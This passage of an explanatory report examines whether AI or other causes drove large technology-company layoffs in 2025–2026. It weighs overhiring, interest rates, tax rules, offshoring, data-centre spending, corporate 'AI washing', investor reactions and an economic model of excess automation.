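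US consumer prices rose about 14% over those three years, and after adjusting for that, staff grew faster than revenue at Microsoft, Alphabet and Salesforce. Microsoft's revenue grew 38% and its staff 53%, compared with 53% and 60% at Alphabet and 60% and 62% at Salesforce. Without the adjustment, revenue grew faster than staff at all three, which would suggest that they did not overhire. Meta clearly hired ahead of its sales and Microsoft probably did too, but the evidence for Alphabet and Salesforce is thin.

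After 2022 the pattern reversed, and revenue grew faster than staff. By 2025, revenue had risen by about 40% at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, and staff by 3% or less. Meta's revenue rose 72% while its staff fell 9%, to 78,865 at the end of 2025 (Meta, 2026).

If Microsoft had needed as many employees per dollar of inflation-adjusted revenue in 2025 as in 2019, it would have employed about 256,000 people instead of 228,000. By that measure, its revenue had caught up with its pandemic hiring before it announced its largest round of layoffs that year. The measure is crude, because cloud revenue depends more on servers than on staff, and a company can be short of engineers and still have too many recruiters.

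### Why the explanation weakens after 2023

The timing of the first cuts is the best evidence for overhiring. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the end of January 2023, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Salesforce had announced large cuts too. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts Meta's cuts over 2022 and 2023 at more than 21,000, in what chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called a "year of efficiency". Technology companies evidently dismissed thousands of people for reasons other than AI.

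Those reasons may have lasted. Axios described a "hiring hangover" that was still affecting the industry in October 2025. Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks technology executives prefer to credit AI with efficiency gains "rather than admit that they overhired", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026). A weak job market could also have prolonged the correction. When few people resign, an overstaffed company can't rely on attrition and has to lay people off.

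Pandemic overhiring becomes a less convincing explanation for layoffs with each passing year. If a company has 20% more staff than it needs and 10% of its staff leave each year, it can return to the right size in under two years by not replacing them. A company that still had a surplus in late 2025 must have lost very few people, grown more slowly than it expected or continued to hire.

Meta's workforce grew from about 67,000 at the end of 2023, after its "year of efficiency", to nearly 79,000 two years later. Condia's *Meta’s $51B Q3 report signals major talent restructure ahead* (2025) reports that Meta's workforce was still growing by 8% a year in September 2025, even as the company cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. Meta may have overhired again in 2024 and 2025, but the pandemic would not explain that.

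### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% in 2023. Higher rates reduce the present value of the income that an engineer's work will bring in later, though they do not raise the engineer's salary.

Suppose a product needs $1 million of engineers' time now and will return $1.3 million in five years. If the company could earn 1% a year on its money elsewhere, that $1.3 million is worth $1.24 million today, so the product is worth building. If it could earn 6%, the $1.3 million is worth only $0.97 million today, and the company would do better to drop the product and perhaps lay off its engineers.

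Higher interest rates probably mattered most for start-ups and unprofitable software companies, which depend on outside investors. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could pay their engineers out of profits. Higher rates also don't easily explain why the largest companies cut staff while investing more, since they should also discourage spending on data centres, which take years to pay for themselves. The Federal Reserve had been lowering rates since September 2024, well before Microsoft and Amazon made the cuts that drew most attention.

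### The tax rule for research costs

A change in US tax law also made engineers more expensive. Section 174 of the tax code covers research costs, including software development. Until 2021, a company could deduct an engineer's whole salary from its taxable income in the year it paid the salary. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and 15 years for work done abroad. Because the five-year period started in the middle of the first year, a company could deduct only 10% of a US engineer's salary in that first year.

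For example, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on US engineers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it would owe 21% federal tax on the other $900,000. It would not have the $189,000 to pay that bill.

The start-up could deduct the other $900,000 over the next five years, so the rule only delayed the tax relief. For a profitable company that could earn 8% on its money, the delay cost about 3.6% of a US engineer's salary. The 15-year rule cost about 8.5% of the salary of an engineer abroad, if the company deducted that salary in the United States.

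In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for US research costs, starting with the 2025 tax year. It also let companies deduct their remaining research costs from 2022 to 2024 more quickly. The earlier Section 174 rule may have contributed to layoffs in 2023 and 2024, particularly at small companies. But it cannot explain why Amazon began cutting 30,000 office jobs three months after the change, when US engineers had become cheaper after tax.

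Large companies gained from the new law. Meta paid $2.0 billion in income tax in the first half of 2026, down from $5.5 billion a year earlier (Meta, 2026). But the law also let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, so Meta's lower payments may be due more to deductions for servers than to deductions for engineers' pay.

### Moving work abroad

A company can also save money by dismissing an employee in the United States and hiring a cheaper one abroad. The tax rule did little to prevent this. If an engineer costs $200,000 in Seattle and $60,000 in another country, the 15-year rule adds only about $5,000 to the cost of employing the engineer abroad.

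If companies were moving many jobs abroad, their US workforce should shrink while their foreign workforce grows. Microsoft's workforce shrank in both places in the year to June 2026, as the dispute over its visa applications revealed. Oracle's did too. According to figures from AskFuzz, its US workforce fell by 16% in the year to May 2026, from about 58,000 to 49,000, and its foreign workforce fell by slightly less, 12%, from about 104,000 to 92,000. *Major layoffs of 2026* (Mullick, 2026) links to an estimate that 12,000 of the people Oracle dismissed were in India, where companies often move work to save money.

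Offshoring in particular teams might not show up in these totals. They also leave out contractors, so a company that outsources work abroad appears only to have cut staff. But offshoring is unlikely to be the main reason for cuts that reduced employment both at home and abroad.

### What the largest companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four largest spenders' planned capital expenditure for 2026 at between $720 billion and $740 billion in total.

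| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The four spent more than $210 billion from July to September, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's October figure is $5 billion lower than its July figure only because other companies delivered computing capacity late. All the plans in the table are higher than in January, and companies have told investors to expect further increases in 2027.

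Most of the recent growth in this spending is for data centres and the chips inside them, though not all of the money is for AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that Amazon's total includes warehouse robots and satellites. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports a forecast that technology companies' spending on infrastructure will almost double, from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026, and reach $1.2 trillion in 2027.

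This has used up most of the four companies' spare cash. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure) at $62 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier.

### What layoffs save

Amazon cut 30,000 office jobs. If each had cost $250,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, the company would save $7.5 billion a year, which is 3.4% of the $220 billion it plans to invest in 2026.

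The saving is small even compared with the increase in Amazon's investment. The company's planned spending for 2026 is $92 billion higher than the $128 billion it spent in 2025. If each job cut saved $250,000, Amazon would have to cut 368,000 jobs to cover that increase, more than its entire corporate workforce of about 350,000.

Layoffs also cost money at first. Amazon executives told investors that third-quarter 2025 results included $1.8 billion in estimated severance costs, according to an AlphaStreet transcript. That is nearly a quarter of the assumed annual saving.

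The same calculation for other companies produces similarly small shares. The costs per job below are assumptions. Meta's is higher because its stock awards alone averaged about $236,000 a year per employee in the first half of 2025. Oracle's is lower because about two-thirds of its staff work outside the United States, often in countries with lower pay.

| Company | Jobs cut | Assumed cost per job | Annual saving | Annual capital expenditure | Saving as a share |
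|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 and January 2026 | 30,000 | $250,000 | $7.5 billion | $220 billion | 3.4% |
| Meta, May 2026 | 8,000 | $400,000 | $3.2 billion | $140 billion | 2.3% |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | 4,800 | $250,000 | $1.2 billion | $170 billion | 0.7% |
| Oracle, year to May 2026 | 21,000 | $150,000 | $3.2 billion | $56 billion | 5.7% |

Even if each job cost twice as much as assumed, no company in the table would save enough from layoffs to pay for an eighth of its investment. The claim that companies cut jobs to pay for data centres is therefore wrong if it means that the saved salaries cover the full cost.

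### How small savings can protect profits

Layoffs matter more for profits than for the investment budget because accountants treat salaries and servers differently. A salary reduces profit in the year the company pays it, while a server reduces profit gradually over its useful life, through a cost called depreciation. If a company buys $6 billion of servers that last six years, it pays the full amount at the start, but its profit falls by only $1 billion a year.

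In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went to data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If Amazon split its $220 billion the same way, and its buildings lasted 25 years on average, that one year's investment would add about $27 billion to its annual depreciation. The $7.5 billion saved through layoffs would offset 28% of that.

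A company can reduce its payroll within months, faster than it can cut most other costs. Once it has bought servers, it must record their depreciation whether or not customers use them. Job cuts provide only temporary relief from this expense. Amazon expects to invest "meaningfully more" in 2027, and each year of investment adds more depreciation, while the saving from cutting 30,000 jobs stays about the same.

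In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion on sales of $201.9 billion, a margin of 13.9% and its highest ever. Without a quarter of the assumed annual saving, or about $1.9 billion, the margin would have been about 13.0%. Growth in cloud computing contributed more, since that business's operating income was $6.4 billion higher than a year earlier.

Amazon's cash position has worsened despite these profits. Its free cash flow, or operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, was $38.2 billion in 2024, according to Amazon (2026), but minus $42.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2026. A full year's saving from the layoffs would cover about 18% of that shortfall. Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan." He is probably right, since operations brought in $168.3 billion over those 12 months and Amazon can borrow the rest. The company did not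 need the layoffs to invest, though they reduce how much it must borrow.

### Meta

Meta made the clearest link between layoffs and investment. On 23 April 2026, chief people officer Janelle Gale told staff that the company would lay off 10% of them, about 8,000 people, on 20 May. According to NPR's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026), she wrote that the cuts were meant to make Meta more efficient and "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making", and called this "not an easy tradeoff".

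Gale did not specify which investments she meant. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) took her to mean Meta's heavy spending on AI. That is the natural reading, because nothing else in Meta's budget was growing nearly as fast. Chief financial officer Susan Li had warned that depreciation and the running costs of data centres would bring a "significant acceleration in infrastructure expense growth", according to Quartz (2026).

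Meta was not short of money. According to Meta (2026), the company made a profit of $60 billion in 2025 and had free cash flow of $12.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, just before the announcement. At the end of June it held $90.3 billion in cash and securities against long-term debt of $83.7 billion. But free cash flow fell to $0.8 billion in the second quarter, when Meta borrowed $24.9 billion, and to minus $2.1 billion in the third.

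Meta also stopped buying back its own shares, on which it had spent $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025. That is seven times what the layoffs would save in a year under the assumption above. If Meta had only wanted cash for data centres, it could have kept the 8,000 people and borrowed a little more.

The layoffs make more sense as a way to protect profit. Meta's depreciation was $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $8.2 billion a year earlier. At that pace, depreciation would rise by about $8.2 billion over the full year, and saving $3.2 billion a year would offset nearly two-fifths of that increase. Meta also decided not to fill 6,000 open roles. At the same cost per job, this would avoid another $2.4 billion a year in spending, although Meta was not yet paying those salaries.

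Even so, Meta's operating margin fell from 40% to 20% in the third quarter of 2026, as costs rose 68% and revenue rose 26% (Meta, 2026). Most of that drop came from a $10 billion legal settlement, without which the margin would have been about 35%, based on the adjusted figure that Gerut reports. The assumed saving from the layoffs is worth about 1.2 percentage points of margin, so Meta's profits would have fallen further without the layoffs.

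Some of the money went to other employees. Meta's share awards cost $4.7 billion more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, although its headcount was 1% lower. That six-month increase was larger than the assumed saving from the layoffs over a whole year. Meta has been competing for AI researchers with very large pay offers, which probably explains part of the increase. "Other investments" may therefore include expensive new staff as well as buildings and chips.

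Zuckerberg told employees in May that Meta was moving another 7,000 of them into AI work, according to Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees*. Some engineers went to a new division that builds AI agents to write code. Meta may later need fewer programmers if those agents work well, but the division is still building them, so its creation is not evidence that they have replaced anyone.

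Meta still counted about 8,000 of the affected employees in its June headcount of 75,472. Without them it would have had about 67,500, almost the same number as at the end of 2023, so the cut reversed nearly all of its growth since the previous round of layoffs. This is consistent with overhiring in 2024 and 2025, but Meta said it wanted to spend the money on something else. Under the wider reading of the counterfactual test, AI caused many of these layoffs, because Meta would have had much less reason to cut costs without the investment boom.

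### Oracle

Oracle, which sells databases, business software and cloud computing, had a stronger financial reason to cut jobs. It invests more cash than its operations generate and covers the difference by borrowing and selling shares. In the year to May 2026, its operations generated $32.0 billion in cash, but its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $23.7 billion (Oracle, 2026). It raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion by selling shares, and planned to raise about $40 billion more the next year.

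Oracle's workforce fell by 13% over the same year, from about 162,000 to 141,000. In March, before the main dismissals began, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had disclosed a restructuring plan expected to cost up to $1.6 billion. By the end of May, Oracle had spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs, up from $374 million the year before, according to GDN Online's *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption* (2026).

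The fall of 21,000 is a net figure that includes hiring and resignations, so it is compatible with outside estimates of up to 30,000 job cuts.

Pandemic overhiring is a poor explanation for Oracle's layoffs. Its workforce grew only 5%, from about 136,000 in 2019 to 143,000 in May 2022, while other technology companies grew by half or more. Oracle then bought Cerner, a health records company, which added many thousands of staff. By May 2026, it had slightly fewer employees than before the purchase. Duplicate jobs after the merger may account for some of the cuts, though Oracle had had four years to remove them.

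Oracle's annual report gave many reasons for reducing its workforce, including acquisitions, poor performance, wider use of AI across the business, and changes in management, products and strategy, according to Verdict (2026). Oracle did not say how many jobs it cut for each reason, so AI may have replaced a few hundred people or many thousands.

The Next Web (2026) cites a Time report that AI agents took over the work of 47 Oracle database administrators in Austin, Texas, under the supervision of three senior architects. Oracle's disclosures do not confirm this. If the report is accurate, AI did replace these workers, but they account for only 0.2% of Oracle's workforce reduction. There would have to be several hundred similar cases for AI to explain most of the reduction.

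A shift of money towards data centres better fits the pattern of the cuts. Oracle largely spared its cloud infrastructure and AI teams, and some of them grew. The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* calls the payroll one of the "levers" for funding construction, and cites an estimate by analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen of how much money the cuts would free.

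Assuming each job cut saves $150,000 a year, Oracle saves about $3.2 billion annually, only 13% of the gap in its free cash flow. It gained far more from customers with large AI contracts, who prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware. But the staff savings recur every year, so they can help support a large debt. At 6% interest, the $43 billion Oracle borrowed would cost about $2.6 billion a year, slightly less than the assumed saving on staff.

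Oracle also protected its profits to some extent. Its operating income rose 17%, as fast as its revenue, even though its capital expenditure more than doubled. Oracle attributed its final-quarter results partly to "operating efficiency actions", which presumably included the layoffs.

### Spending without comparable layoffs

Building data centres on this scale does not seem to force a company to make large job cuts. Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft together announced nearly 50,000 cuts in the first seven months of 2026, about 6% of their corporate staff, according to a Financial Times analysis reported by PYMNTS. The analysis lists Alphabet among the largest spenders on AI, but not among the companies behind those cuts.

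Alphabet was under similar financial pressure. It planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. It has reduced some teams and offered voluntary exits, but its headcount at the end of 2025 was slightly higher than in 2022.

Alphabet's larger profits may have given it more room than Oracle had to absorb the cost of data centres, but the difference in profits between Alphabet and Microsoft is less clear. That cost gives managers a reason to look for savings, but they can also accept lower margins, borrow more or stop buying back shares. Meta did all three and also laid off 8,000 people.

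## Why would a company name AI as the reason, or deny it?

Overhiring and the cost of data centres are awkward reasons to give for layoffs, and citing AI can make the same cuts look like progress. But a company that cites AI risks angering its staff, customers and politicians, so some companies deny that AI played a part. Investors have not reliably rewarded layoffs attributed to AI. Surveys suggest that employers often cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work rather than because it already does, although the best-known figure makes the difference look larger than it is.

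### The charge of AI washing

In January 2026, the consultancy Oxford Economics said it suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*). It had found little sign in national data that AI was replacing workers at scale. Its economists argued that investors would rather hear about AI than about weak demand or excessive hiring. This remained a suspicion, because national data can show that AI has replaced few people but not why a particular company mentioned it.

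Carl-Benedikt Frey, who thinks many companies want to impress investors, told the Financial Times that he hadn't seen "any compelling evidence" that these firms were automating a lot of work, according to The Irish Times. Averbook's *What the March 2026 AI Jobs Data Actually Tells Us* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also said that companies blame AI for unrelated layoffs. Altman has conflicting interests, because OpenAI benefits when companies advertise how much work AI can do but could face stricter regulation if the public blames AI for unemployment.

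Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that headlines attribute layoffs to AI when the companies have said only that they expect AI to cover the work. He said the companies are "just hoping" it will.

These critics describe more than one kind of behaviour. A company that blames AI for its own overhiring is misleading the public, while one that cuts jobs because it expects AI to take over the work may be honest but wrong.

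Managers may also want to justify what they have already spent on AI. Ma (2026) argues in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that heavy investment in AI puts them under pressure to show a return, and that cutting staff is a quick way to produce one. According to CIO Dive, nearly a third of chief executives told the benefits company Businessolver that reducing headcount was their key aim in adopting AI. An executive with that aim has a reason to credit AI even with cuts the company would have made anyway. For a company that sells AI, the claim is also free advertising, as when Benioff used Salesforce's smaller support department to promote Agentforce.

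### The executives' reply

Dorsey and Benioff maintain that the gains are real. They know their own businesses better than outsiders do, and Benioff could point to a product that was already answering customers' questions.

Many other executives have seen less benefit from AI. Ma cites a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which about 90% of executives believed AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. KPMG chief executive Tim Walsh said most companies could not yet see a return on the AI they were using, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). John Graham, a finance professor who helps run a survey of finance chiefs, told Fortune (2026) that the benefits were "not really showing up yet in revenue".

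These averages can't refute Dorsey, because Block could be an exception. The Gartner survey is a better test of the general claim. If companies were able to cut staff because their AI projects succeeded, those with the best returns should have made cuts more often. But Kaohoon International's *Gartner Says Autonomous Business and AI Layoffs May Create Budget Room* reports nearly equal rates at companies with high and low returns. One would expect this if many of the cuts had other causes or came before the results.

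Forrester's analysts say that clients regularly ask how to carry out a chief executive's order to lay off 20% of staff and replace them with AI. Nine times out of ten, the client has no mature AI application for the work and has not begun to build one, according to Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*. Companies with a working system are less likely to ask a consultancy this question, so the share without one is probably lower among all companies planning such layoffs.

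An article from the University of Sydney (2026) offers an explanation between the two positions. Technology executives may believe that AI will change software development but not yet know how, so they cut staff, expect the same output and leave the remaining teams to work out how to use AI to keep up. AI would then be a real reason for the layoffs, even though no system was ready to take over the work.

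### Why a company might deny it

Companies need their remaining employees to use AI, and those employees may resist if they think colleagues lost their jobs to it. Ma and colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and they became sharply more negative after a company announced AI layoffs. Productivity was higher at companies whose staff felt better about AI, though this may be because staff like AI more where it works well.

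Denying that AI was involved removes only one cause of resentment. Layoffs harm morale as much at a profitable company as at a struggling one, according to Glassdoor research cited by Fortune (2026).

Customers may object too. If a bank announces that AI has replaced its support staff, customers can expect to deal with a chatbot the next time something goes wrong. Half of the Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Ma cites feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, so politicians have an audience for criticism of AI layoffs. But a denial offers limited protection, as Senator Gallego sent Amazon his questions a month after Jassy said AI had not driven the cuts.

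Companies can also change their account when their audience changes, as Salesforce did after months of criticism of Benioff's podcast remark. A denial that AI caused layoffs is therefore no more disinterested than a claim that it did, and both need to be checked against what happened to the work the laid-off employees had done.

### Do investors reward AI layoffs?

The Financial Times compared companies' share prices with the Nasdaq, a US stock index dominated by technology companies, over the 30 trading days after they announced job cuts. Companies that cited AI as a factor trailed the index by almost 10%, while those that gave other reasons trailed it by about 4% (Flanagan, 2026, *Tech’s Layoff Wave Is a Hiring Problem Wearing an AI Costume*). Fewer than half of the companies' shares had risen the day after the announcement.

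Neither Flanagan nor The Irish Times, which republished some of these results, gives the number of companies in each group. That number matters because in a group of 20, one company whose shares fell 60% would lower the average by three percentage points. The 4% figure also needs some caution because it comes only from Flanagan's article, which puts Block's layoffs in May instead of February.

Even if both figures are right, investors may not have been punishing companies for mentioning AI. Many of the companies that cited it made software, and their shares had already fallen because investors feared AI would damage their businesses. Suppose software shares trail the Nasdaq by 10% over a typical 30 days and other shares match it. If 80% of the companies citing AI make software, and only 20% of the other companies do, the two groups will trail by 8% and 2% on average. This six-point difference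 matches the one in the Financial Times analysis, although no investor in this example reacted to any announcement.

Struggling companies may also be more likely than thriving ones to cite AI, because they have more to explain and can use it to suggest a recovery plan. Horses for Sources' *Over 27 million jobs are exposed to AI-evaporation across the Global 2000* reports that 28% of the large companies with the least developed use of AI planned workforce cuts, compared with 2% of the most advanced. This is only weak support, because a company that is slow to adopt AI may be financially healthy, and the figures do not show which companies blamed AI for their cuts.

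CNBC's count is weak evidence of a much larger penalty. CNBC followed 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI, and 13 were trading lower on 15 May 2026 than when they announced the cuts, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026). Those 13 had fallen by around 25% on average, but if the other ten had risen by 32.5% on average, the average change for all 23 would be zero. Chance could also explain the 13 falls, since 23 coin tosses produce 13 or more heads about a third of the time. CNBC also measured each company over a different period and did not subtract wider market movements.

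Academic researchers usually measure how share prices move around the announcement itself, so that other news has less time to affect them. Ma and colleagues did this for AI-related layoffs at US public companies over the past five years and found an average return close to zero. The reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases. Block was an exception, as its shares jumped.

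Investors therefore do not generally reward layoffs attributed to AI, but companies may still be AI washing. Executives may have hoped for a reaction like Block's, or thought investors would respond better to AI than to the real reason. A company whose shares trailed the market by 10% after it cited AI might have trailed by 15% if it had admitted that customers were leaving. Researchers studying share prices cannot observe how the same company's shares would have moved if it had given a different explanation.

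Investors could also reward companies less for citing AI as they learn to distrust the claim. Cappelli described research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to raise their share price but never carried out. He said share prices stopped rising on such news a few decades ago because investors had begun to notice the practice.

Flanagan suggests that Amazon and Microsoft deny that AI caused their job cuts partly because they have noticed how investors react. In Amazon's case, at least, the Financial Times figures cannot have prompted the denial, because Jassy made it nine months before the newspaper published them.

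### Cuts made in anticipation of AI

Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who heads the Return on AI Institute, wrote in Harvard Business Review in January 2026 about cuts made in anticipation of AI. They surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*. Only 2% of organisations had made large staff cuts tied to AI they had already put into use. Nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected AI to raise productivity later.

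The survey also found that 60% had cut staff in anticipation of AI, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. Davenport and Srinivasan's full report therefore describes "actual or planned" cuts in anticipation of AI as thirty times as common as cuts from its actual implementation. Scaled Agile's headline, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value*, omits the word "planned".

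The ratio of thirty appears to compare anticipatory cuts of any size with only the large cuts that followed implementation, so it is not a fair comparison. If another 15% of organisations had made small cuts after putting AI into use, the ratio would be 60 to 17, or about 3.5. Neither HRTech Cube nor Human Resources Director reproduces the survey question, so it is unclear how many of the 60% had only planned to cut staff. The survey counts organisations, so it does not show what share of lost jobs came from anticipatory cuts.

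Scaled Agile, which sells business training, sponsors the institute, according to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet*. The report recommends more training, so the sponsor benefits from its conclusions.

A survey by the consultancy McKinsey supports the general finding, but with a smaller difference. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% in 2026 said it had. Even so, 39% expected reductions over the following year. The 14% is far below Davenport and Srinivasan's 60%, but their figure includes planned cuts, which may account for much of the difference.

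Davenport and Srinivasan's survey also gives executives some support, since 45% reported a great deal of value from AI and another 45% reported moderate value. But only 9% named generative AI as the most valuable type, while half chose analytical AI, such as forecasting software, and 40% chose rule-based automation. Most of the reported value may therefore come from older technology rather than the chatbots and coding agents that companies credit when they announce layoffs.

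### The AI Layoff Trap

Companies may also cut more jobs than is good for them as a group, even when each correctly judges what AI can do. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which this happens because workers are also customers. A company that replaces its staff keeps all of the savings, but the loss of the workers' spending falls mostly on its rivals.

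The model has N identical companies that share an industry's sales equally. Each task occupies one worker, and AI can do it equally well for less, but each further task costs more to automate than the one before. Dismissed workers recover only part of their lost pay, and workers spend a fixed share of their income on the industry's products. In the basic version, the companies' owners spend nothing on those products and wages do not change.

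A company that replaces a worker paid $100 with AI that costs $30 saves $70. If the worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, their income falls by $70. If workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven companies share that loss equally, the one that automated the job loses $5 and its six rivals lose $30 in total.

The company therefore gains $65 from automating the post, before the cost of installing the system, while the industry as a whole gains only $35. Suppose the installation cost is zero for the first post and rises by $1 with each percentage point of posts automated. Each company will then automate 65% of its posts, although all seven would earn the most if they stopped at 35%. In general, the excess automation is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where ℓ is the spending the industry loses with each automated post and k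 measures how quickly the installation cost rises.

The table applies the model to this example. It shows how one company's profit changes, per original post, compared with no automation anywhere.

| | Six rivals automate 35% | Six rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| The company automates 35% | +$6.13 | −$2.88 |
| The company automates 65% | +$10.63 | +$1.63 |

Whatever its rivals do, the company earns $4.50 more per post by automating 65%. But when all seven companies do so, each earns $1.63 instead of $6.13, and workers' total income falls by 45.5% instead of 24.5%. Knowing this in advance doesn't help, because a company that holds back alone earns the least.

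The excess automation grows with the number of companies, since each bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would automate only as much as is good for its profits. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because each company also hopes to take customers from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when all of them automate.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated task by the amount of sales rivals lose, which would be $30 in the example. The company's gain from automating a post would fall from $65 to $35, matching the industry's gain, and the company would stop automating at 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would help workers recover more of their income and so reduce the tax needed later.

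They find that other remedies work less well. A universal basic income would help people who lost their jobs, but companies would save just as much by automating. A tax on profits would not change the most profitable level of automation. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits would reduce excess automation but not eliminate it. A voluntary agreement would fail because each company would gain by breaking it.

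### Where the argument is weak

The claim that companies lose from the trap is relative to companies that agree to hold back, not to companies without AI. In the example, each company still earns $1.63 more per post than it would without automation. It would earn less than it would without automation only if AI cost more than $35 per post. Cheaper AI could therefore leave owners better off and workers much worse off, a more familiar conflict than a trap that harms both.

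The result also depends on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with workers who spend half of their income this way, which seems far too high for one industry. A software engineer dismissed by Block probably spent very little on payment services. If the share were 2%, companies would automate 1.2 percentage points too much instead of 30. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in others, so a model of a single industry understates the problem. That is reasonable, but it makes the trap a problem for the whole economy, where central banks, which the model leaves out, can respond to weak spending.

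In a later version of the model, owners also buy some of the industry's products, which reduces the excess automation but does not eliminate it. With the numbers above, if owners spent half of their profits on these products, each company would automate about 61% of its jobs instead of 65%. All seven companies would earn the most if each automated 35%.

The model also assumes that dismissed workers do not recover all of their lost income. If they found equally well-paid work, the problem would disappear, and if they found better-paid work, companies would automate too little. Past studies found that displaced workers had large, lasting earnings losses. In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, by contrast, about 82% of dismissed workers had jobs again at the end. Companies also grew as they adopted AI, so adding roughly 100 AI workers reduced the number of people in work by only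 about 12. Those numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they show how much the trap would shrink if AI mostly filled new jobs.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas take some companies' claims at face value when they introduce their model. They write that Salesforce replaced 4,000 support agents with AI, which the company denies, and that employers cited AI in more than half of over 100,000 technology layoffs in 2025. They may have reached that share by dividing Challenger's 54,836 AI-attributed cuts, which cover every industry, by layoffs in technology alone. The model's mathematics does not depend on either claim, but the claims make the trap seem more imminent than it may be.

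Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that they may be identifying "a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis". They suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing companies, such as customer support. Amazon's record profit margin after its office job cuts does not fit that pattern, but Amazon has too much market power to be a good test of the model.

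The proposed tax would also let companies save money by denying that AI had replaced anyone. To collect it, the government would need to know which tasks a company had automated. A tax authority could demand payroll and purchasing records, but these would not always show whether the company had replaced a dismissed worker with software, reorganised the work or given it to the remaining staff.

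## Do employment data show AI replacing technology workers?

Employment data do not show AI displacing workers across the US economy, but they do show employers hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs exposed to AI, including software development. Most of this evidence concerns reduced hiring, so it reveals little about the people Microsoft and Amazon laid off. The best evidence on layoffs comes from California, where unemployment claims have risen since 2022 among workers exposed to AI in technology sectors and around San Francisco.

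### The economy as a whole

If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in occupations it can automate should fall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes how researchers from the Brookings Institution and the Budget Lab at Yale looked for such a fall in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They measured what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix of occupations. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this began before AI was widely used. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

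This method would miss a fairly large loss of technology jobs. About 163 million Americans have jobs. If all 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 had happened, and everyone affected had moved to a different occupation, Yale's measure would have risen by only 0.09 percentage points. A programmer who found another programming job would not have changed the measure.

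Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that productivity growth should have accelerated if AI were replacing workers at scale, and that in general it had not. This test has the same weakness, because producing the same national output without those 142,393 workers would have raised output per worker by less than 0.1%, too little to notice in national statistics.

As of June 2026, Goldman Sachs used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI, Lichtenberg reports. A loss of that size would not be visible in the national total, because revisions to that total can be larger. When the government published its November figures, it lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs, an average of 39,000 a month.

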